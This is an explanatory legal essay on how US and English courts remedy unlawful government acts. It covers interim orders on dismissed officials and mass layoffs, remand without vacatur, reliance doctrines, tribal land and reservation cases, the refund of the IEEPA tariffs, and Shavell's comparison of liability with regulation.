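The best explanation of the government's side comes from *Trump v. Wilcox*, a May 2025 order about members of two other boards. The Court saw a greater risk of harm in letting a dismissed officer keep exercising executive power than in keeping a wrongly dismissed officer out. A dismissed officer can later receive back pay. If she stays and then loses her case, she may have cast deciding votes she had no right to cast, and the president cannot recover the months in which she used his power after he had dismissed her. The Court also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements.

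This argument is stronger for some officials than for others. Gwynne Wilcox would have given Democrats a majority on the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, so keeping her there could have changed its decisions. Slaughter would have been the only Democrat on the FTC, so the Republicans could have outvoted her every time.

Keeping officials out can also do permanent harm. For most of 2025, the labour board lacked the three members it needed to decide cases because Wilcox was absent. The other board in that case, which hears appeals by dismissed federal employees, had the same problem until October. Justice Jackson, concurring in Cook's case, wrote that the government had shown no injury beyond the president's objection to a governor's use of her power. She thought the greater danger was that he could intimidate the rest of the central bank.

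### Can a court order an official back?

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president may dismiss FTC members at will because the FTC exercises executive power. When it took the case, the Court had also asked whether a court may prevent someone's removal from public office at all. The decision's two listed holdings do not answer that question. Trump had been entitled to dismiss Slaughter, so there was nothing to reverse.

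The Supreme Court came closer to answering this question in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The government argued that a court could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit and might award only back pay at the end. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a president could then dismiss a governor for an absurd reason and keep her out for years. A court may keep a governor in office during the case if she meets the usual test for a preliminary injunction. Cook was likely to succeed because Trump had not given her notice of the charges and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether he had good cause, and he may still be able to dismiss her after a proper procedure.

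The history Roberts relied on may limit the ruling. In England and America, the judges who issued injunctions once sat in separate courts and could not finally decide who was entitled to an office. That required a different proceeding, such as *quo warranto*, which makes the officeholder prove the right to the office. In the meantime, an injunction could protect "the actual incumbents" from interference. Cook, who had never left, fitted that description better than Slaughter would have, because the government had excluded Slaughter for four months before any judge ruled.

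If later courts give weight to whether an officer is still in office, a president who shuts the officer out on the first day will be in a stronger position than one who waits for a judge. But Roberts rejected the government's argument about "reinstatement" in general terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets the decision as clarifying the remedies for dismissed officers more widely. Courts' power to make interim orders is now fairly secure for the Federal Reserve. How far that power extends elsewhere matters less than it did, because few other senior officials are still legally protected from dismissal.

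### Dismissing half a department

Dismissing thousands of employees is harder to reverse. On 11 March 2025 the education secretary, Linda McMahon, announced cuts that would reduce her department's staff from 4,133 to 2,183. The reduction included about 600 people who took buyouts. Justice Sotomayor wrote in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *McMahon v. New York* (2025) that employees lost access to their files at once and could not hand over their work. She added that some units had orders to list the tasks the law required of them, but that the lists were not due until two days after the dismissals.

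States, school districts and unions sued, arguing that only Congress could close the department. On 22 May a judge in Boston ordered it to take the employees back, and the First Circuit refused to stay the order. The Supreme Court stayed it on 14 July without giving reasons, and most of the dismissals took effect on 1 August.

The government said it was only cutting waste. It had not asked the justices to rule that it could abolish the department. It argued that the plaintiffs' injuries were speculative, that disputes about federal jobs belong before specialised boards, and that the judge could not order reinstatement or had ordered too much of it. It would also have had to pay the employees while the case went on, with little prospect of recovering the money if it won.

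Sotomayor answered that paying some salaries was a small cost compared with the harm to students. She gave the example of a technical college in Washington State that needed the department's approval to enrol students on federal aid. Approval had previously taken less than seven weeks, but this time it took 18 and a half. The college enrolled fewer than a fifth of the students it expected that term. If the states eventually win, a court could restore the office that issues these approvals, but it could not reverse the enrolment lost that term.

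In December 2025 the department itself recalled more than 200 employees of its civil rights office because complaints were piling up. It had paid them to stay at home for most of the year. Other court orders had delayed their dismissals, so they were still on the payroll and could go back to work.

Far less survived at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid and had about 10,000 staff. In February 2025 a judge stopped the government from putting thousands of them on leave. He lifted the order two weeks later, finding that the employees had not shown irreparable harm and probably had to take their complaints to the specialised boards. In March another judge found that the closure was probably unconstitutional. He ordered the government to restore the remaining employees' access to their computer systems and to arrange for the agency to get its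 headquarters back if the legal challenge succeeded. The Fourth Circuit suspended his order ten days later. By 1 July, when the State Department took over the surviving programmes with a small fraction of the staff, the agency's experienced workforce had gone.

In March 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ordered six departments to take back thousands of recently hired employees, but the Supreme Court suspended the order in April. In his final judgment in September, he ruled that the government had directed the dismissals unlawfully. But he did not order reinstatement, because "too much water has now passed under the bridge". Many of the employees had found other jobs, and many of their old posts no longer existed. He instead ordered corrections to their records, which gave poor performance as the reason for their dismissal.

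### Interim orders that decide the case

An interim order is supposed to protect the court's ability to give a useful judgment later, but Alsup's final judgment came too late to restore the jobs. In *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy*, Goldsmith (2025) studied 18 interim orders that the Supreme Court issued on Trump's policies between January and August 2025. The government won the vast majority of them. He observes that such orders fix the legal status of a presidential act until a final ruling, which often takes a long time, and that they sometimes resolve the case.

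The Court's interim orders also influence other cases. In July 2025 the Court suspended the reinstatement of three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission because their case resembled *Wilcox*, in which it had issued a brief order about two other officials. This was nearly a year before the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Goldsmith thinks the Court was protecting its own authority, both over lower courts and against a president who might defy it. He rejects the charge that it was appeasing a lawbreaking president. Some justices also worry about saying too much at this stage. Alito complained that the majority in Cook's case had written a full-length opinion on an undeveloped record. Roberts quoted Justice Barrett's warning about "lock-in risk", the risk that the Court could commit itself to a legal position before hearing the full argument.

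In *McMahon*, the majority gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether it thought the layoffs were lawful, the plaintiffs lacked standing or the judge had chosen the wrong remedy. If the remedy was the problem, the Court could have narrowed it to cover only the employees who approved colleges and processed payments. That would have cost the government much less and prevented much of the harm that the states had documented.

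## When does reliance keep an unlawful government act in force?

Judge Alsup did not reinstate thousands of unlawfully dismissed employees, partly because many had found new jobs. Other judges have left unlawful permits, taxes, convictions and land purchases in place because people had come to rely on them.

### When an agency changes its mind

Reliance can also have the milder effect of limiting how an agency may drop a policy. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the broadcasting regulator's decision to start treating isolated swear words on air as indecent after years of letting them pass. An agency need not prove that its new policy is better, but it must explain the change more fully if people have seriously relied on the old one. The Labor Department failed that test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). It had accepted since 1978 that car dealers need not pay overtime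 to service advisers, then reversed itself in 2011 with almost no explanation, so the Court refused to defer to the new rule.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) involved roughly 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children and had no right to stay. A 2012 programme let them live and work in the country for renewable two-year terms. The government ended it in 2017 because the attorney general thought it unlawful. By then participants had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes. Chief Justice Roberts held for a majority of five that the department should have considered this reliance before ending the programme. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought reliance on an unlawful programme was irrelevant.

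None of these decisions gave anyone a right to keep the old policy. The department in *Regents* could have considered the participants' reliance, explained its decision and ended the programme anyway. Reliance is more powerful after a court has held an act unlawful, because the judge may leave the act in force to protect people who relied on it.

### Sending a decision back

The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and they normally do so by vacating it. But a court can instead send the decision back to the agency to fix and leave it in force in the meantime, a remedy called remand without vacatur.

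The usual test for whether to leave an unlawful rule in force comes from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The commission charged the companies it licensed an annual fee. It exempted universities because they could not pass the cost on to anyone, but it never properly explained why a uranium processor with the same complaint had to pay. The court considered two factors. The first was how serious the flaw was, and so how likely the agency was to have made the wrong choice. The second was how much disruption vacating the rule would cause if the agency might later restore it. The commission could probably explain the difference in treatment, and if the rule were vacated, it would have to refund the fees and might never recover them, so the court left the rule in place. Slottje's *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* reports that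 judges still disagree about how to balance the two factors, and some critics think the words "set aside" leave no room for balancing.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows how long a decision can stay in force this way. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued in July 2016 to stop the pipeline from crossing under a lake the tribe depends on for water. Judge Boasberg refused an early injunction, and oil began to flow in June 2017. That month he found three errors in the Army Corps of Engineers' environmental review. In October he declined to vacate the approval because he did not think the errors were fundamental or incurable.

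The Corps tried again, and in 2020 Boasberg ruled that it should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. This time he cancelled the easement, the permission to cross federal land, and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. In January 2021 the D.C. Circuit upheld the cancellation but reversed the shutdown because he had not made the findings that an injunction requires. He then refused an injunction because the tribe had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. Oil therefore kept flowing under the lake without a valid easement, even though the tribe had won on the law twice.

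### Officials who never validly held office

Under the *de facto* officer doctrine, which the Supreme Court described in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office remain valid even if the appointment was defective. Such an official may have signed thousands of orders before anyone discovers the defect. Without the doctrine, anyone who disliked a past decision could try to overturn it by looking for a flaw in the official's appointment.

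The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ryder v. U.S.* (1995) limited the *de facto* doctrine. A military court had convicted James Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard, of drug offences. Two of the three judges on his appeal were civilians appointed by a transport department lawyer, although the Constitution reserves such appointments to the president, the courts and heads of departments. Ryder objected while his case was still before them. A higher court agreed with him about the appointments but upheld his conviction under the doctrine. The Supreme Court reversed and gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. It reasoned that people would have no incentive to challenge doubtful appointments if a successful challenge brought no remedy. It distinguished an 1891 case in which a defendant had not challenged his judge's authority until after he was sentenced.

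The same issue arose when Lindsey Halligan, an ally of President Trump, became the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia and obtained indictments of the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Comey challenged her appointment 25 days after his indictment. The government answered that she was at least a *de facto* officer. In November 2025 Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases, writing that everything flowing from the appointment "must be set aside", the ABA Journal reported.

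The government could seek a new indictment of James, but two grand juries refused to return one. Comey was better protected because the five-year deadline for charging him had expired days after his indictment, and Currie suggested that an invalid indictment does not pause that deadline. Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*, reported that the Justice Department was asking the Fourth Circuit to restore both prosecutions. Two of the three judges appeared to think the prosecutions must fail because of the appointment, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

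### Rulings that apply only to the future

Courts can also protect reliance by announcing a rule and refusing to apply it to the past. Gaines Huson hurt his back on an oil rig off Louisiana in 1965 and sued just over two years later. His suit was timely under the law as courts then understood it. While it was pending, the Supreme Court decided in another case that state law governed such rigs, and Louisiana allowed only one year to sue. In *Chevron Oil v. Huson* (1971), the Court declined to apply that ruling to him. It considered whether the ruling had established a new principle, whether applying it to the past would help or hinder its purpose, and how unfair that would be.

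That test protected an injured worker, but governments soon used it to keep money they had collected unlawfully. Virginia taxed the pensions of retired federal employees but not those of its own retirees. In 1989 the Supreme Court held a similar Michigan tax unlawful, and 421 federal retirees asked Virginia for refunds. The state courts applied *Chevron Oil* and refused. Virginia estimated that refunds could cost it about $440 million, and *Harper and Its Aftermath* cites an estimate of more than $2 billion for all the states with such taxes.

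The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Harper et al. v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). It held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule to all cases still open, including those about earlier events. Judges may not decide case by case whether the rule applies retroactively. Virginia could still choose the remedy, but if the retirees had no proper chance to contest the tax before paying, it had to refund the money or otherwise equalise the treatment retroactively, for example by taxing its own pensioners for the same years. Virginia's highest court ordered refunds in 1995.

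Even after *Harper*, a court can protect reliance by accepting that an act was always unlawful but refusing to repay anyone. For several years Congress charged large bankrupt companies higher fees in most of the country than in Alabama and North Carolina, and the Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in 2022. Two years later, in *Office of the United States Trustee v. John Q. Hammons*, it held 6–3 that equal fees from then on were a sufficient remedy. Refunds would have cost the government about $326 million. The majority noted that the companies, unlike some taxpayers in earlier cases, had been able to contest the fees before paying. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the companies were entitled to their money back.

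### *Sherrill* and the tribes of New York

From 1790, federal law forbade anyone to buy tribal land without federal consent. New York bought most of the Oneida Nation's reservation anyway. In 1997 and 1998, the tribe bought back some plots in the city of Sherrill that it had last held in 1805, and refused to pay city property tax on them. It argued that its sovereignty over the plots had revived because they lay within its old reservation and it owned them again.

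In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected the Oneidas' claim by eight votes to one. Justice Ginsburg relied on laches, a doctrine that bars a claim when the claimant has waited unreasonably long and the delay would harm others. New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, almost all its residents were non-Indian, and a patchwork of tribal and city land would be hard to administer. She noted that the tribe could ask the federal government to take the land into trust, which would exempt it from tax. She also left in place an earlier decision allowing the Oneidas to sue for damages.

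The Second Circuit soon extended *Sherrill*. The Cayuga Nation had won $247.9 million for land that New York acquired in a similar way. The award included $36.9 million for the value of the land and 204 years' rent, plus about $211 million in interest (Second Circuit, 2005). The court held that *Sherrill* barred the whole claim, and in 2010 it dismissed the Oneidas' claims to more than 250,000 acres on the same ground.

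Laches normally depends on the claimant's fault, which is hard to find here because federal courts were largely closed to these suits until 1974. Kathryn Fort argues that the courts have used laches to give private owners a title they never had, although an old maxim says that laches can scarcely do so. The reliance of today's homeowners is a strong reason not to evict them, but the trial judge in the Cayuga case had already refused to evict anyone. When the appeals court took away the damages as well, it protected the state that had broken the law. The court explained that the damages depended on a right to possession that the tribe could no longer assert, but this does not answer the objection that its ruling protected the lawbreaker.

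### *McGirt* and the reservation under Tulsa

Fifteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a long-standing practice in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). An Oklahoma court had sentenced Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, to 1,000 years plus life for sexual offences against a child. Under federal law, only the federal government may prosecute an Indian for such crimes on a reservation. McGirt argued that his crimes had taken place on the Creek Reservation, about three million acres that include most of Tulsa. Oklahoma had prosecuted people there for more than a century as though the reservation no longer existed.

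The Court agreed with McGirt by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that the treaties had created a reservation and that only Congress could end it. Congress had broken up the tribe's land, abolished its courts and let settlers buy most of the plots, but no statute had ended the reservation. Later practice could help explain an ambiguous statute, but Oklahoma had identified no ambiguity. Oklahoma's practice was also a poor guide to the law, because state courts had admitted in 1989 that for decades they had wrongly tried Indians for crimes on another category of tribal land. Gorsuch wrote that unlawful acts "are never enough to amend the law", however long they continue.

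Gorsuch thought courts should first say what the law is and deal with reliance later, through deadlines, laches and the rules that stop prisoners from raising old objections. Many prisoners would also rather finish a state sentence than risk a longer federal one.

Roberts, dissenting, warned that the reasoning would extend to four more tribes and 19 million acres, where 1.8 million people lived. Thousands of convictions were in doubt. Federal prosecutors might lack the resources to retry the cases, and by then witnesses would have died and memories faded. He doubted that procedural rules would protect the convictions, because Oklahoma's courts had said that a prisoner can raise a lack of jurisdiction at any time. Taxation, zoning and family law would become uncertain too. In his view, the century of settled practice was evidence that Congress had ended the reservation. The tribes had also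 told Congress that Oklahoma had no reservations.

Part of his warning came true. In 2021 Rowland, writing for Oklahoma's highest criminal court, applied *McGirt* to land of the Quapaw Nation, and the state could no longer prosecute a pending charge of indecent acts with a child. But the same court held that year that *McGirt* did not reopen final convictions, which protected most of the old cases roughly as Gorsuch had expected. McGirt himself pleaded guilty in federal court and received 30 years.

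*McGirt* departed from much of the earlier case law. *McGirt v. Oklahoma and the Past, Present, and Future Reservation Boundaries* observes that courts had often rewarded unlawful acts by treating a reservation as smaller. *McGirt* did not overrule *Sherrill*, and the two decisions can be reconciled, because a court can refuse to enforce a legal right even if practice cannot extinguish it. That distinction helped the Oneidas very little. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), after Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ginsburg, the U.S. Supreme Court let the state prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Justice Gorsuch dissented, writing that the Court no longer stood firm as it once had.

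### Britain's delayed quashing orders

English judges used to be stricter. When they made a quashing order, their equivalent of vacatur, they normally treated the unlawful decision as if it had never been made. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court had already found that the Treasury had no power to freeze terrorism suspects' assets in the way it had. The court refused even to suspend the quashing order while Parliament passed a new law, because that might suggest that the freezes were still valid.

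The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 also lets courts in England and Wales suspend a quashing order until a set date, or remove some or all of its effect on the past. Suppose a council has unlawfully charged 10,000 drivers £50 each for parking permits. An ordinary quashing order would expose the council to £500,000 in refunds. An order that operated only from the day of judgment would stop the charge but treat the earlier payments as lawful. The judge must consider both the people who relied on the decision and those who would gain from quashing it. The government's bill would have made judges presume in favour of these milder orders, but the House of Lords removed the presumption.

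The suspended order is the better of the two devices. In 2023 a High Court judge used one to give the Home Office and Kent County Council a few weeks to replace an unlawful arrangement for lone children seeking asylum. The deadline forced them to act, whereas an American remand without vacatur usually does not force action. An order that applies only to the future is harder to defend, because the drivers who were right that the charge was unlawful get nothing.

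### Reliance that the wrongdoer created

The weakness of all these devices is that an agency that acts unlawfully and quickly can create the reliance that later protects its act. The Corps and the pipeline company knew about the Sioux tribe's suit from 2016, and every year of operation gave more refineries and oil producers a reason to want the pipeline left open.

Courts have partly closed this route. In the Dakota Access appeal, the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Corps could justify skipping the full study, rather than whether it would probably approve the pipeline again after doing one. Most agencies could say that they would reach the same decision, so the second test would have excused almost any missing study. The D.C. Circuit (2018) had already rejected a similar argument about a uranium mine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the project proceed despite an inadequate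 survey of Sioux cultural sites, because the tribe had not proved irreparable harm. The court replied that, without a survey, the tribe might be unable to prove harm until the mine had caused it, and then "it will be too late".

Going ahead with a project after learning of a suit should count heavily against a claim of reliance, as it does when a private defendant finishes a building. But agencies can influence when a suit begins. Opponents of a gas pipeline must ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to reconsider its approval before they can go to court. The commission used to give itself extra months to answer, during which companies could take land and build. The Environmental Defense Fund asked it in 2018 to reconsider the Spire pipeline to St Louis. The commission refused in November 2019, the month the pipeline opened. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit ended this way of delaying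 suits, and in 2021 a panel vacated Spire's approval, partly because leaving it in force would encourage the commission to let companies build first.

But by then, households in St Louis depended on the gas. Spire's local utility had given up some of its other supplies, and the company warned that as many as 400,000 customers could lose their heating in winter. Those customers had not chosen the pipeline, and the court could not punish Spire's haste without putting them at risk. The commission kept the gas flowing by issuing a temporary permit and then approving the pipeline again in December 2022.

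## When can money make up for what was done?

Compensating households in St Louis would not have heated their homes that winter. Money is a much better remedy when an unlawful act only took money and there is a record of every payment. This was the case with the tariffs President Trump began imposing in February 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on national emergencies.

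Two small importers won an injunction against the tariffs that May, but the judge suspended it during the government's appeal. Trade Law Daily reported that he wanted to protect the president's ability to respond to economic and security threats. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Allen, Egan and colleagues report in *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* that the customs agency had by then collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, on over 53 million entries (customs records of shipments). The Court gave no instructions about refunds, and Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, expected the refund process to be a "mess".

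### How a customs payment becomes final

An importer pays an estimated duty when goods arrive. Customs officials later set the final amount in a step called liquidation, typically 314 days after entry. They can change that amount on their own initiative (reliquidation) for another 90 days, and the importer has 180 days to protest. If nobody acts in time, the liquidation becomes final even if the duty was unlawful.

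Suppose a company imported kettles on 1 March 2025. Officials would have liquidated the entry around 9 January 2026, and the company could have protested until early July, well after the Supreme Court's ruling. But some kinds of entry, including many small consignments, liquidate almost at once. If an entry liquidated on 1 June 2025, the deadline to protest passed in late November, almost three months before the ruling.

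Importers asked the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, to halt liquidation until the Supreme Court had ruled. The trade court refused in December 2025. The government had said it would not oppose reliquidation if the tariffs proved unlawful, so the judges thought importers could still get refunds and saw no irreparable harm.

After the ruling, officials kept liquidating entries with the tariffs included, and they had paid no refunds when Judge Richard Eaton held a hearing on 4 March. That day he ordered refunds for every importer, although the suit was brought by one company, Atmus Filtration. This first order left out entries whose liquidation was final, according to Orrick's *Court of International Trade Orders Refunds for IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). He added them three weeks later, according to Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Clarifies Broad IEEPA Tariff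 Refund Eligibility*.

| Date in 2026 | What Eaton ordered | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Refunds on entries not yet liquidated, or liquidated but not final | All importers |
| 27 March | Refunds on finally liquidated entries too | All importers |
| 17 April | An injunction covering all of these entries | All importers |
| 21 July | Reliquidation of entries liquidated more than 80 days earlier | Importers in the 3,700 or so pending suits |

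The July order overlapped with the earlier ones because the government said it could not reopen a final entry without a court order in the importer's own case.

### Paying the money back

The customs agency had never issued refunds on this scale. It processed refunds on about 338,000 entries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Liberty Justice Center's *New Refund Data Shows Continued Progress on IEEPA Refunds*. At that rate, refunding 53 million entries would have taken about 157 years.

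The agency therefore built an online system called CAPE. An importer or its customs broker uploads a list of entries, and the software removes the tariff codes and recalculates each duty without the tariff. It then schedules the entries for liquidation or reliquidation, with a manual check if officials want one. The Treasury combines the refunds and pays them electronically. Importers must apply and register for electronic payment to get a refund, and Allen and colleagues thought less sophisticated importers would miss out as a result.

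The first payments went out around 11 May, and Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026) reports a total of about $100 billion by the end of July. Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, uses Treasury figures to put customs refunds from May to September at $134 billion. That total includes interest and perhaps $3 billion in refunds of non-IEEPA duties, judging by the $7.5 billion refunded in the whole previous fiscal year. On these figures, the government had returned somewhat less than four-fifths of the tariffs about seven months after the ruling.

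A third phase of tariff refunds opened on 6 October, but only for importers who had sued and obtained a court order, according to IDEX's *US Begins Limited Third Wave of Tariff Refunds*. Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reports that US Customs and Border Protection cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks of that phase.

### Does every importer have to sue?

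The remaining legal dispute is mostly about finally liquidated entries. The customs agency estimated in June that these accounted for $11.4 billion, or about 7 per cent of the tariffs. The government has appealed against Eaton's orders to refund importers who never sued over such entries. It relies on *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision against universal injunctions. Eaton thinks his court is different because it alone hears these disputes and its authority covers the whole country.

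ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reports the government's reply that the other importers can sue within the time limit. That limit is two years, so the earliest claims could expire in February 2027. Finkelstein, in *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now*, warns that importers who wait for guidance may lose their claims. Law professor Barry Appleton told reporters that the government appeared to have the better legal argument, but that a refund "should not be a reward for litigating".

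A class action may settle the matter first. Eaton certified a nationwide class on 8 October. Lieff Cabraser welcomed the decision in *Plaintiffs in IEEPA Tariffs Class Action Issue Statement on Certification* (2026) as a way to help importers who cannot afford to sue. On 10 November the class's lawyers asked Eaton to order refunds for all members. The government has until 9 December to respond, according to Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes that relief for the class could make the appeal moot.

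After *CASA*, Appleton is probably right about the universal order, but a class action would avoid that problem because it makes the other importers parties. The government also has little reason to insist on thousands of separate suits over the money. According to the Liberty Justice Center, nobody at the June hearing claimed the government was entitled to keep it.

### Who is still out of pocket?

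The agency can refund only the importer of record, the person or company that paid the duty. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* notes that these importers may keep the money, though some have promised to share it.

Suppose an importer paid a $10 tariff on a kettle and raised the price by $7. A $10 refund leaves the importer $7 better off than if there had been no tariff, ignoring lost sales, and the customer is still $7 worse off. Bisaha (2026), in *Businesses are getting tariff refunds. Why aren't consumers getting their cut?*, reports that many consumers may never get anything back. As taxpayers, consumers also help pay the interest on the refunds, and some of that interest goes to foreign companies, according to Talking Points Memo's *Foreign Companies Have Netted Millions in Tariff Refunds*.

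Small shops that bought from a wholesaler are in the same position as consumers. Other small firms imported directly but struggled with the refund application. *'We're Left Behind.' Some Small Businesses Not Expecting Trump Tariff Refunds* (Bramwell, 2026) describes owners who had given up hope of repayment.

Even a full refund with interest can leave an importer worse off. If a toy company borrowed $200,000 at 15 per cent to pay the tariff and got a refund a year later with 6 per cent interest, it would receive $212,000 and owe $230,000. It would get nothing for the orders it turned down or the staff it dismissed. If it closed in the meantime, the refund might go to its creditors, but the business would not reopen. *Refunds From the Trump Administration’s Unlawful Tariffs Are a Windfall*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, puts the average extra cost of the administration's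 tariffs to small-business importers at $426,000 over 18 months.

### Barriers to suing the government for money

The importers can recover their money because Congress has consented to suits over import duties. Its consent to other claims has large gaps. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows damages for many wrongs by federal employees, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion or for injuries suffered in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the foreign-country exclusion applies even if officials planned the wrong in the United States. That exclusion could defeat claims by the deported Venezuelans for what happened to them in the Salvadoran prison.

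Suing an official personally is no easier. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, lost his job after telling Congress about cost overruns on a transport plane. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a president cannot be liable in damages for official acts. Another rule shields most other officials unless the law was clearly established. This favours those who do something new, because no court has yet ruled on it. No general statute lets people claim damages from federal officials for violating the Constitution, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Court made clear that judges should hardly ever allow new kinds of claim without one.

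Congress allows contract claims against the government but sends the large ones to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but usually cannot order an agency to do anything. In *NIH v. APHA* (August 2025), the Supreme Court applied this limit to research grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had cancelled hundreds of grants that it associated with diversity programmes, gender identity and other subjects it no longer wanted to fund. A judge in Boston had ruled this unlawful and vacated both the cancellations and the internal guidance behind them.

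The Court suspended the first half of that judgment by five votes to four. The majority thought an order to restore the grants was really an order to pay money under an agreement, so the claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority of five left the ruling on the guidance in force. Justice Barrett was the only justice in both majorities. As a result, researchers had to challenge the policy in one court and the loss of their grants in another. Another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit over the same facts is pending elsewhere, so researchers may also have to choose which case to pursue first.

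The majority thought the government faced irreparable harm because it might never recover money it paid out during the case. The researchers had said they could not continue without the grants, and the majority took this as a sign that they could not repay them either. Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed to the harm on the other side, including abandoned drug trials and studies that would lose their validity after years of work. Her objection is serious because an award several years later might cover the unpaid part of a grant, but researchers could not use it to resume a trial whose patients had left.

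### Losses without a price and defendants without money

Some losses have no market price, so legislators or juries have to choose a figure. A person wrongly imprisoned for a federal crime can claim up to $50,000 for each year in prison, or $100,000 for each year under a death sentence. These limits do not depend on what the prisoner missed, such as a child's early years.

Courts do not always award money for the loss of a right itself. In *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986), a school had suspended a teacher after complaints about his lessons on human reproduction. The Supreme Court held that a jury could compensate him for harm such as lost pay and distress, but could not add a sum for the importance of the constitutional right. Someone who loses a right without any other provable injury may therefore get only a token award.

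A defendant may also be unable to pay. The lenders in the Serta case were large financial firms, so an award of more than $400 million against them was worth having. But in January 2014, a chemical leaked from a Freedom Industries tank in West Virginia and contaminated the water supply of about 300,000 people, and the company filed for bankruptcy eight days later. Residents eventually got a settlement of up to $151 million, but it came from the local water company and the chemical's manufacturer.

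### Paying for harm or preventing it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm after they cause it with regulating their conduct beforehand. He identified four conditions that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, liability works better, because the company can choose the right precautions itself.
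- **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed the company's assets, regulation works better, because the company has no reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns.
- **The chance of escaping a suit.** If victims may not sue, perhaps because each lost little or nobody can trace the cause, regulation again works better.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has happened, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

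Suppose a company stores chemicals in a tank with a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, and a leak would do $50 million of damage. A lining that costs $300,000 a year would prevent leaks. The expected damage is 1 per cent of $50 million, or $500,000 a year, so the lining is worth buying.

A company with $60 million in assets will buy it if it expects to pay for any leak in full. A company with $10 million can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $100,000 a year and it saves money by leaving the tank unlined. In general, if a precaution costs *C* a year and removes a yearly risk *r* of harm *H*, a company with assets *A* and a chance *q* of having to pay will take it only if

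**C < r × q × (the smaller of A and H)**

If liability is certain, the company needs at least $30 million in assets before the lining pays for itself. Even a wealthy company may not buy it if victims have only an even chance of recovering damages (*q* = 0.5), because the company's expected cost then falls to $250,000.

A rule requiring the lining would solve both problems but could be wasteful elsewhere. If the tank stood in a remote place where a leak would do only $20 million of damage, the expected damage would be $200,000 a year, less than the lining costs. The company would probably know that, but the regulator might not. Shavell concluded that societies generally need both liability and regulation, because neither alone leads to the right precautions in every case.

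Like regulation, an injunction can prevent harm that the defendant could never pay for. With the tariffs, liability should work well, at least for importers, because the government could repay them and had a record of what each one had paid. It works badly for shoppers, who each lost a little and have no claim against the government.

### Can money restrain officials?

In Shavell's account, companies take precautions because they pay damages out of their own money. Schmidt and Metzger argued in 2026 that money alone cannot restrain officials who treat the law as a price. Such officials think the government may break the law if it is willing to pay, much as a developer thinks he may infringe a neighbour's right if he only has to pay for it.

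The official is in an even better position than the developer, because someone else pays. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against American police officers. The political benefits of an unlawful act also come at once, while the government may not have to pay until years later, under a different administration. Daryl Levinson's *Making Government Pay* (2000) argues that governments respond to political incentives, which may have little to do with how much money they pay out.

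The tariffs support part of this argument, because refunds to American importers did not cancel the concessions that several governments made in trade deals while the tariffs were in force. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump imposed a 10 per cent levy on imports under a different law, which allows such charges for up to 150 days. That law gave him a better legal basis, so the new levy was not simply defiance. But importers again paid first and sued for refunds afterwards. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump’s Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*, reports that a fruit importer and a chemicals manufacturer filed a proposed class action in early December, more than four months after the levy ended. Their claim for money should keep the case from being moot.

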